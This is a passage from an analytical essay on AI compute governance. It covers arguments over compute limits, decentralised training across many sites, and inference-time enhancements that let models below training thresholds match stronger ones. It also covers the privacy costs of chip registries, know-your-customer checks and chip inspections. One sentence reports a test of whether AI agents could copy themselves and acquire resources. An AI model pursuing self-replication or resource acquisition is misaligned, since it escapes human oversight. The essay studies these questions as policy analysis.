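Gloor asked whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive while developers were still ramping up their spending on compute or after that spending had peaked. If it arrives during the ramp-up, racing ahead now mostly brings the dangerous moment closer and does little to prevent a sudden jump, because developers still have plenty of room to spend more. Using up the overhang early helps only if transformative AI needs so much compute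 that it arrives after spending peaks. Opponents of a limit therefore have to be confident that transformative AI is far away, or argue that going without a limit would do more good if it is far away than harm if it is near.

He thought slowing down too late was the worse mistake because it could be impossible to undo. Slowing down too early might be a waste, but if transformative AI was more than ten years away, a few developers who evaded the limit couldn't yet do irreparable damage. The argument is strong for people who already think transformative AI might be near and very dangerous. But it gives less weight to the ordinary drawbacks of a limit, and its claim that an early limit does little harm depends on governments being able to keep the limit or end it gradually.

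Gloor was right that developers in 2023 were still in the ramp-up. Quarterly spending on AI chips later rose 16-fold, which shows that they had a great deal of room to increase their budgets. That room existed without any limit on compute, though a limit during such a period could add to it.

Supporters and opponents also disagreed about when delay is most useful. Many people working on AI safety expected it to be most useful once models were almost dangerous and researchers could study them directly. By that reasoning, a government should save its limit on compute for later. Gloor agreed in part, because if somebody had spent billions to train GPT-3 many years early, researchers would have had longer to study a useful model. But he doubted that anyone would recognise the right moment, and thought it might already have come. Even a perfect limit on compute could not hold AI at that stage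 indefinitely, because algorithms would keep improving.

A fixed limit conflicts somewhat with the proponents' hope of using the leaders' head start. It stops the leaders from using their larger budgets for larger training runs, while followers can keep growing until they reach the limit. The access effect continues, and the leaders lose much of the advantage that was supposed to protect everyone else. AI Impacts noted this as a separate drawback of capping compute. Gloor accepted that a limit could make the frontier more crowded, but considered unprepared work on ever larger models no better. He suggested that leading companies could keep using models they had trained before the limit, and that companies with a good safety record could get permission for larger runs.

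These exceptions would preserve some of the head start, but they would turn a simple ceiling into a licensing system whose details matter greatly. They also address only part of the objection. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful overall from the claim that it would make a pause less helpful than it seems. The second claim is much easier to defend. A jump after three years could cancel some of the time gained, but the limit would do more harm than good only if the jump were large and dangerous enough to outweigh whatever good people had done with those years. Gloor wanted governments to start almost immediately, but he would have accepted a short wait for a better-designed rule because a sloppy one might block later improvements.

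## Could training be spread over many small sites?

Proponents expected governments to notice very large training runs because the chips would sit in one place. If developers could join many small sites through ordinary internet connections, governments would have no single large building to find. Researchers call this decentralised training, and by 2021 some were already doing it with very small models.

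### Why the chips sit together

During training, each chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each of the model's parameters. The chips then average their gradients, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way, and move on to the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second. A chip does no useful work while it waits for an update, so developers pay for very fast links and keep the chips close together.

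Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen without those links. Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If each correction takes 32 bits, a full gradient comes to about 2.7 terabytes, and a site has to send and receive that much at every step:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits

A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second, so one exchange would take more than eight days. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. With one exchange per step, the exchanges alone would take over 5,000 years. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can send 28.8 trillion bits a second to the rest of its data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. At that speed, the same exchange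 takes about a second and a half.

### Sending less data

Sites can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often. In November 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which every site starts with the same model and trains it alone for many steps. Each site then sends the total change in its weights, the sites average these changes, and all of them continue from the result. Epoch AI reports that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the time spent on exchanges from over 5,000 years to about 11.

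Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because their copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations. In later tests, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. Epoch AI extrapolates, very roughly, that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

Sites can also compress each message. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model trained with SparseLoCo, a method that combines compression with less frequent exchanges. It divides the weight changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so the message shrinks by a factor of

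(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each site keeps a record of the changes it didn't send and carries most of them over to the next round, so it eventually sends a small correction that keeps recurring.

If sites could use this compression and also train alone for 500 steps between exchanges, the exchanges in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take less than a month in total. But nobody has shown that the two savings combine so well at that size. Lidin and colleagues had their sites train alone for only 30 steps at a time, and at that rate the exchanges would take about 1.2 years.

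Both methods normally require each site to hold a complete copy of the model. As *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) points out, this excludes machines with little memory. The alternative is to split the model into stages of a few consecutive layers. Each machine runs its own stage and passes the intermediate results to a machine that holds the next, and the corrections travel back the same way.

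In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues noticed that splitting a model this way becomes more practical as the model grows. In their simplified version, each stage multiplies two n × n matrices. The amount of calculation grows with n³, but the amount of data to pass on grows only with n², which they called the "square-cube law". Doubling n gives each machine eight times as much to calculate but only four times as much to send, so a slow connection holds it up less.

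The system can also handle machines that drop out. A machine can pass its results to any other machine working on the next stage, and machines move from quiet stages to busy ones. Training continues as long as each stage has at least one working machine.

### What researchers had managed by 2023

Early experiments did spread training over many sites, but on a small scale. For *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021), Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues recruited 40 volunteers to train sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. The volunteers contributed time on 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 running at once, and the researchers added 16 cheap cloud processors. Each device worked at its own pace, and the devices exchanged gradients only after the group had finished a large batch. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight of Nvidia's V100 data-centre chips.

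sahajBERT did about as well on two Bengali tests as a much larger model trained on 500 data-centre processors. But it had only 17 million parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as GPT-3. It also reused the same weights in several layers, which reduced the data that volunteers had to exchange.

A year later, in *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2022) tested training a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 64 processors, with simulated connections between eight cloud regions, from Oregon to Tokyo. Their program searched for the best way to divide up the work, giving the tasks that exchanged the most data to the machines with the fastest links. Training was 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than in a data centre, even though the network was up to 100 times slower. However, they assumed that no machine failed and didn't train the model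 to completion.

Ryabinin and colleagues allowed for failures. They trained a language model on low-power cloud processors with connections of under 200 million bits a second. The model had one billion distinct parameters, but would have had about 13 billion if it had not reused them across its layers.

These experiments showed that slow connections were less of an obstacle than many people assumed. But all the models trained in them were far smaller than frontier models, so the experiments didn't prove that a frontier model could be trained this way.

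### The proponents' reply

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described massively decentralised training as "currently technically infeasible", which was a fair summary of the evidence for frontier models. But the doubt was mainly about the future. Citing work by Yuan and colleagues, they accepted that major progress could let developers split a run across several smaller data centres, which would make it harder to identify the relevant ones.

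They added in a footnote that decentralised runs would probably still need enormous resources. This is the stronger argument, because spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of operations it takes. Somebody still has to obtain the chips and pay for the electricity, and the methods that reduce network traffic usually waste some compute. The argument is weaker if thousands of people donate machines they already own.

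There were also good reasons to expect progress in decentralized training. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that almost everyone in AI would gain from it. Large companies struggle to find enough electricity in one place, start-ups and universities would like to pool their hardware, and Chinese developers have to make the most of the chips they can get. Even this critique considers it unlikely that frontier training will ever run on millions of personal devices.

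### The largest runs since 2024

The table shows the estimated training compute of four of the largest published attempts to train a language model from scratch over the internet, and compares it with the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4. The estimates for the four attempts use the six-operations rule.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
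| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 8,300 times as much |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as much |

Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind when they published it. It used about one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3 and about one fortieth of the estimated compute for GPT-4. It did about as well on standard tests as the largest Llama 2 model from 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2, but did slightly worse on several tests of common sense. Size alone isn't enough to produce a capable model. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU,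 which is no better than guessing among the four possible answers to each question.

Communication had become a much smaller problem. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, but its sites needed only 70 seconds to exchange updates after every 20 minutes of training, so their chips were busy about 94 percent of the time.

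Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run. A program checked whether each participant's contribution improved the model, and rewarded useful work through a blockchain. But participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, which cost far more than most volunteers could afford. The run accepted contributions from up to 20 participants at a time and averaged about 17. Spreading the chips over many sites makes each site harder to notice, but the chips still come from the concentrated supply chain that proponents wanted to use.

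Pluralis-8B comes closer to what critics had imagined. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines, most with consumer graphics processors, joined and left over 40 days. No participant held the whole model. The run got 63 percent as much training out of its hardware as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre.

Together, these machines processed about 170,000 tokens a second. By the six-operations rule, that is roughly equivalent to 30 H100s running at 30 percent of top speed. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 1,800 years. By the same calculation, the Covenant-72B network was equivalent to about 230 H100s, compared with 20,000 in the cluster Amazon announced in 2023.

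Reinforcement learning, a later stage, is easier to spread out than this initial training. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Sites can generate attempts with a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each other. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralised run of this kind by the end of 2025. It used more than 800 machines, but its developers started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. They trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

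### One company, several large sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such community projects from large companies that split a training run between their own data centres. The companies are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

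Epoch AI also worked out how a company might spread a far larger run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The run would use 10 gigawatts of power and 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4. The sites would exchange a full update in under a quarter of a second, through 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Epoch AI estimated that this network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. It still expected companies to prefer single campuses where they could get enough power, because a network of sites is more complicated to build and run.

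Spreading a training run over sites in this way does little to hide it. Each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 megawatts, more than ten times as much as the chips and servers in Amazon's 2023 cluster. A regulator would need to consider a company's sites together, but it would have no trouble finding them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treated a single large building as the normal case, but its argument about visibility depends only on the sites being large.

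### Could internet training catch up?

Epoch AI thinks slow connections probably won't prevent frontier-scale training over the internet, though many of the methods for doing this are untested at that scale or in combination. It considers the supply of compute the harder problem. Since 2020, the compute used in decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

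Epoch AI looked at other projects that combine many people's machines to see how far such growth could go. Folding@home, in which over 700,000 volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second in 2020. A network that fast could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. They are no use for training AI, but the same money would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks had room to grow but were unlikely to catch up this decade. Leading companies have little reason to help, since they can afford more efficient data centres.

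The latest runs suggest slower growth than Epoch AI's trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, about the same as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate the gap would not close.

Regulators still have to take these projects into account. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that rules should be designed with distributed training in mind and recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing and chip tracking. Epoch AI points out that, because of decentralised projects, a government watching large data centres may miss any model small enough to train without one.

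Judging by Covenant-72B, developers could train a model with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP across many small sites in early 2026. The reporting threshold in the US executive order, 10^26 FLOP, is about 200 times higher, so decentralised training hardly affects a rule aimed at frontier models. It is a more serious problem for a compute limit meant to hold back a fixed capability, because that limit might have to fall to the size of the Covenant-72B run within a few years.

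## Does a limit on training miss what models gain after training?

Regulators who use a compute threshold assume that a model's training compute indicates how capable, and so how dangerous, it can be. But a user can get much better results from the same trained model by having it reason at length, try a hundred times and check its work with other software than by taking its first answer. By 2023 researchers had found that such methods could improve results as much as training with 5, 20 or even 100 times the compute.

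### How a finished model gets better

The simplest method is to ask more than once. If a model solves a certain problem in 1 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^k

That comes to 63 percent for 100 attempts and 99 percent for 500. But developers still need a way to recognise the right answer. This is easy when the answer is a computer program that must pass a set of tests, or a formal proof that software can check. For other problems, developers can take the most common answer or train a second model, known as a verifier, to rate the answers.

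A model can also do better within a single attempt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has the model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. In a search, a program has the model propose several next steps, rates them and pursues the most promising. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a calculator or a web browser.

Agent programs combine several of these methods. Auto-GPT, the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, has GPT-4 divide a goal into smaller tasks, rank them, store them in a memory and carry them out, with internet access. Most of these methods use extra inference compute because the model produces more text for each final answer. Others need a little fine-tuning first.

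### Search in place of training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made an early measurement of the tradeoff between training and inference using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. He then varied how many points in the tree the trained models searched before each move, from 1 to 512.

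On a nine-by-nine board, a model with a tenth of the training could play equally well by searching about 15 times as much. Jones had expected compute used during play to be much less valuable than compute used in training, and was surprised that one replaced the other so easily. He reasoned that a search only has to deal with the current position, while training has to prepare the model for every position.

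Hex is a very small problem, and Jones could train a perfect player for that board in under three hours on one gaming processor. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) extended his results and looked for similar tradeoffs elsewhere. They found that the rate of exchange in Hex varied with the player's strength. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for having a tenth of the training, and the tradeoff disappeared near perfect play.

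For language models such as GPT-4, they expected the size of the trade to depend on the task:

| Task | Increase in compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve a sequence of reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts, such as coding and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

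The bottom row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their curve over twice the range of the data, and on an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. When the model could submit only a few of its answers, cutting training compute by a factor of ten required 28 times as much inference compute.

A hundredfold saving is still larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that people could use GPT-4 to imitate, on some tasks, a model larger than any in existence. They didn't expect ordinary customers to see this, because a company with millions of users has a strong incentive to keep each answer cheap. But the company could run a much more capable version for its own research or for a few clients, so a regulator who tested only the public version would underestimate what the company had.

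### Gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed a wider range of what they called post-training enhancements. They compared these by working out how much extra training would have brought the same benefit. If a model trained with C operations performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with C′ operations does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

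Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time cost of fine-tuning was typically below 1 percent of the original training compute:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
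| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| A verifier that picks one of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| A search agent | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Repeated attempts helped even more in programming. A small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, did better with a million attempts at each problem than a version trained with 100 times as much compute did with a thousand. The small model was about a thirtieth of the size, so each attempt took less compute, and the million attempts took only about 33 times as much inference compute as the larger model's thousand.

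Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Some of the larger models in their comparisons had been trained inefficiently, which exaggerates the gain, and they found smaller benefits when they checked chain-of-thought prompting on newer models. Researchers also tend to report the tests on which their method does best. If extra training barely improves a test score, almost any enhancement will appear to be worth an enormous amount of training. The gains from combined methods don't simply multiply. The low costs of these methods are better established than the exact gains, and they matter at least as much to a regulator because they let many people make the improvements.

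The comparison can't be made for some abilities, because a model without the added software can't do the task at all. One team connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory robots, and the resulting system could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. Another team tested whether agents could copy themselves and acquire resources. The agents managed easy tasks, such as searching files for a password, but failed at harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

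### A model below the line

By common estimates, GPT-3.5 took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth as much as GPT-4. The EU later set a threshold between the two, at 10^25 FLOP. Yet on HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs, GPT-3.5 running inside a search agent called LATS scored higher than GPT-4 did with basic prompting.

LATS considers five options at each of up to eight steps, and calls the model twice for each option, once to write it and once to reflect on it. It therefore uses up to

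5 × 8 × 2 = 80

times as much inference compute as asking once.

For a single user this is still very cheap. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that running a language model once, which produces one token, takes roughly the square root of its training compute. That is 1.4 × 10^12 operations for GPT-3.5 and 4.5 × 10^12 for GPT-4. If a solution is 500 tokens long, GPT-3.5 with LATS needs about 5.7 × 10^16 operations per problem, and GPT-4 needs 2.2 × 10^15. Training GPT-3.5 took 1.8 × 10^25 fewer operations, so the extra cost of running it cancels that saving only after

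1.8 × 10^25 / (5.4 × 10^16) ≈ 330 million problems.

HumanEval suits this kind of search unusually well because software can check the answers. GPT-3.5 with LATS was not as good as GPT-4 in general, and a developer could also use LATS with GPT-4, which would restore much of GPT-4's lead. The threshold therefore still separates the stronger model from the weaker one if people use both in the same way. It fails if the regulator is worried about a fixed level of ability, because the model below the threshold has reached that level without further training.

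### What proponents said before and after 2024

Proponents did little about this problem before 2024. In their review of earlier work, Davidson and colleagues cited a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and others, who favoured regulating frontier models, for its brief discussion of improvements made after release. Pilz and colleagues responded to doubts about efficiency in November 2023 with a model that left the problem out, since it treated performance as depending only on the compute used in development.

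The proponents had been told about this problem. Villalobos and Atkinson thanked Anderljung for comments on their report, and Davidson and colleagues thanked both Anderljung and Girish Sastry, the first author of the proponents' main paper. Davidson and colleagues wrote that systems for monitoring large quantities of chips might identify the training of frontier models but would miss cheap enhancements made afterwards. They wanted governments to extend their rules to enhancements and to the use of models, and developers to test models with the best enhancements available and leave a margin for future ones.

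The replies came in 2024 and were mostly concessions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended training compute as "currently" the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Later that year, Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues (2024) discussed post-training enhancements and inference compute at some length in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They accepted that developers could shift compute from training to inference and get an equally capable system below a threshold. They thought that adding inference compute to the measure might make it more accurate but could be impractical, because developers rarely publish the necessary data.

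They proposed treating a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination, and setting it low enough to leave a safety buffer. If the concern is a model with the abilities that 10^26 FLOP of training would bring, and enhancements can be worth a 30-fold increase in training, the threshold has to drop to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The buffer makes sense for a reporting rule, which places a fairly small burden on developers of harmless models. With a ban, the burden would be much greater, because the ban would also cover many models that nobody had enhanced.

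### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Users could already ask models to reason step by step, but OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do it well. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) describes a chart from the announcement showing that the model's score on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute for each problem.

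*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on several science and mathematics tests, reasoning models did as well as ordinary models of similar scale would have done with about ten times the training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to reason sometimes takes very little additional data and compute, and that developers can pass the results on to smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. The paper concludes that any measure of performance should include inference as well as training.

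With reasoning models, improving a model after its initial training run went from a possible loophole to the ordinary way of building a leading model. The usual definition of training compute covers only that initial run, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. A regulator can fix this by counting the later stages too. The compute that customers use months after release is harder to include, because nobody knows the amount yet when the developer has to report.

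### Does a training threshold still mean anything?

Ord argued that inference scaling threatened the whole approach of regulating models by their training compute, because users could use it to bring a model below the threshold up to the level of those above it. The main limit he saw was that many methods stop helping after a certain point, so a person who gave a model like GPT-4 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it. But he also reproduced results in which scores kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. As a partial fix, he suggested keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for initial training and adding a lower one beside it.

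Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on public results for recent models. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has an interest in the answer because its proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP.

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as models used more tokens, whichever half-year the models came from. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every level of inference compute. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute used 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the others. He writes that making up for ten times less training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, more inference compute, but these two token counts differ only 14-fold. Both figures fit the range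 that Villalobos and Atkinson expected in 2023.

A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained five times as much from additional inference as the smaller model did, though the smaller model gained more on some easier tests. If the hardest tasks are also the most dangerous, these results favor training thresholds, because additional inference would help small models least on the most dangerous tasks.

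Ruiloba Portilla concluded that thresholds were weaker than before but still useful. That seems right when a model makes a single attempt, however long it reasons. But his data didn't cover repeated attempts with a check on the answers, where Villalobos and Atkinson had found by far the largest savings. They had named hacking as a task where answers might be easy to check, because an attack either works or fails. Newer models could also generally use more tokens before their scores peaked, so a buffer large enough for today's models may be too small for the next ones.

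He was more worried by another of Ord's arguments. A developer can use a lot of compute on inference to get unusually good answers from a model, train a new model of about the same size on those answers, and then repeat the process. Ordinary users would get the improvement without paying for the extra inference. Nobody outside the companies can see how much they already do this. However, the cost of running one broad set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median of 73-fold a year, which makes such training data much cheaper to produce. A regulator could make a training threshold cover this process by counting the compute used to generate the data.

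*Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing rules and found that none attached a duty to inference. It still recommends training thresholds for identifying models that may be highly capable, but says they can't govern what people do with those models afterwards. Heim and his colleagues had accepted a similar view in 2024. It gives thresholds a much narrower role than early proponents hoped for.

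### More chips to run models

The same change can also make control of chips more important, because the extra inference requires chips too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that AI developers were using about four times as much compute for inference as for training, and predicts that the share of inference will grow. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives the example of a developer that uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another 10^26 to run it. The developer can double the output by running twice as many copies or, within limits, by doubling the training compute to get a more efficient model. Total compute rises to 3 × 10^26 in both cases. A regulator who counts only training compute would notice only the second kind of increase, while one who counts chips would see both.

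The number of chips matters most for people who want to run many copies of a model. By the rule of thumb used above, Amazon's 2023 cluster of 20,000 H100s could produce about 1.3 million tokens a second from a model like GPT-4. That is enough for about 27,000 agents working at 50 tokens a second, while a machine with eight H100s could support about ten. The real numbers would be lower, because chips running a model are often idle while data loads from memory, but the ratio between the two would be similar. Someone who steals or downloads a powerful model can therefore do far less with it than a company with a large data centre.

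GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, another edition of Ord's essay, therefore predicts that heavy inference at deployment will make open-weight models somewhat less important. But it also predicts less need for power-intensive data centres, which weakens the case for controlling chips. Copies of a finished model that answer separate questions don't need to exchange updates, as the chips in a training run do, so their owner can spread them across many ordinary buildings. The US executive order of October 2023 covered large clusters whatever their purpose, but, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, only those with fast networks and more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s running at top speed in one place.

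Even when inference runs on scattered chips, governments can still limit how many chips a country or company buys, because they come from the same few factories. Looking for large buildings works less well as a way to find the chips, and so does designing chips to run freely on their own but not join large clusters. Proponents had usually treated limits on purchases together with these controls on large clusters.

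A limit on chips for inference would become less effective over time, as a limit on training does. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that the same compute could support about 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier.

How much the need for chips hinders an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. A campaign that needs thousands of agents at once, such as mass fraud or attacks on many networks, takes a lot of hardware, and a cloud company could notice a customer renting it. An attacker who needs one good answer, such as a design for a toxic chemical, can run a single model slowly on a few chips, so even an 80-fold increase in inference compute is a small expense.

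## Would monitoring chips mean surveillance?

A government can respond to a customer renting thousands of chips only if the cloud company keeps track of its customers and shares what it knows. Most proposals for compute governance therefore began with collecting information. Critics feared that a system built to monitor AI developers would end up being used to monitor everyone else, since people now do so much of their work, politics and private life on computers.

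The danger of surveillance depends on the scheme. Some proposals would record little more than who owns a chip, while others would let inspectors check how a company had trained its models.

### What each scheme would record

The simplest proposal was a chip registry. Companies that make, sell or resell AI chips would report every transfer, and each chip would carry a unique identifier, so a government could look up how many chips a company owned. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that governments already track many economic transactions. US businesses, for instance, must report cash payments of more than $10,000. But they wrote that policymakers should settle some questions before creating a registry, such as how an oppressive government might misuse it and how far it could exempt small owners.

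A registry shows who owns chips but not who uses them. The October 2022 controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips but not from renting them through the cloud, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap with customer checks modelled on those in banking.

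Under their scheme, a cloud company would use the chip-hours it billed each customer to calculate how many operations that customer had run. Customers approaching a threshold, which might start at the compute used to train GPT-4, would have to identify themselves. A corporate customer would name its directors and board members and describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for. Its key staff, and anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it, would give their full names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers.

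Most of this information would stay with the cloud company, which would tell the government only about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested warning signs were fairly specific, such as being on a US sanctions list or requesting far more compute than the leading models needed. Others were much looser, such as having a director with a position at a research institution in a "country of concern" or transferring large amounts of data to or from such a country. A legitimate company might therefore attract suspicion because of where one of its directors worked. Sastry and colleagues noted that export controls can similarly give the impression that governments are targeting researchers for their backgrounds.

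| Scheme | What it would record | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | The owner of each AI chip and every transfer | Whoever runs the registry |
| Reports under the US executive order of October 2023 | Large clusters, the largest training runs, large foreign cloud jobs and the results of safety tests | The US government |
| Know-your-customer checks | Chip-hours, broad purpose, and the identity of large customers and their owners | The cloud company, and the government for high-risk customers |
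| Shavit's inspections | Traces of the models trained on each chip, backed by detailed records that the owner keeps | Inspectors, who would see the traces and the results of their checks |

### Inspecting a training run

The last scheme in the table is by far the most ambitious. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government or a rival country could verify that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules.

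At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would copy whatever part of a model's weights was in the chip's memory to the owner's own storage. The chip would keep only a hash, a short string calculated from those weights that identifies them. Anyone who has the weights can recalculate the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The owner would also keep a "training transcript", which includes the training data, the settings and copies of the model from various stages of training.

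Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and ask the owner to account for each hash. To protect its secrets, the owner would load the transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trusted and that had no connection to the outside world. One program would repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether they led to the saved copies, and another would check whether the run had followed the rules. The inspectors would learn the result without seeing the data or the model.

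How intrusive this would be depends partly on the number of chips to inspect. Suppose an owner has C chips and uses n of them for a year on a forbidden training run. Each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, and inspectors want to catch the run within t days of its end, with probability p. The number of chips they have to examine each year is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (n / C) × (1 − e^(−f × t)))

The fraction n / C is the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run, and the last bracket is the probability that it saved a snapshot in the period. With a snapshot every ten days and a period of 30 days, the probability of a saved snapshot is 95 percent.

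An owner of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP in a year using 314 of them at full speed. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year. A run the size of GPT-3's would take only ten chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 for the same chance of detection. A regulator who keeps lowering a limit as algorithms improve would therefore need far more inspections to enforce it.

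Shavit assumed there would be ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, which 232 inspectors could do by checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. His assumption about the number of chips has held up well, since the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 already had about three quarters of the computing power he allowed for.

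The inspections would also affect people who train only small models on AI chips. A hash does not show whether a snapshot came from a long run or a short one, so the owner of an inspected chip would need a transcript for every run on it. A university would have to document its small experiments as a large company would. Shavit wanted to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research, but he had not worked out how inspectors could confirm that nobody had joined the exempt chips into a large cluster.

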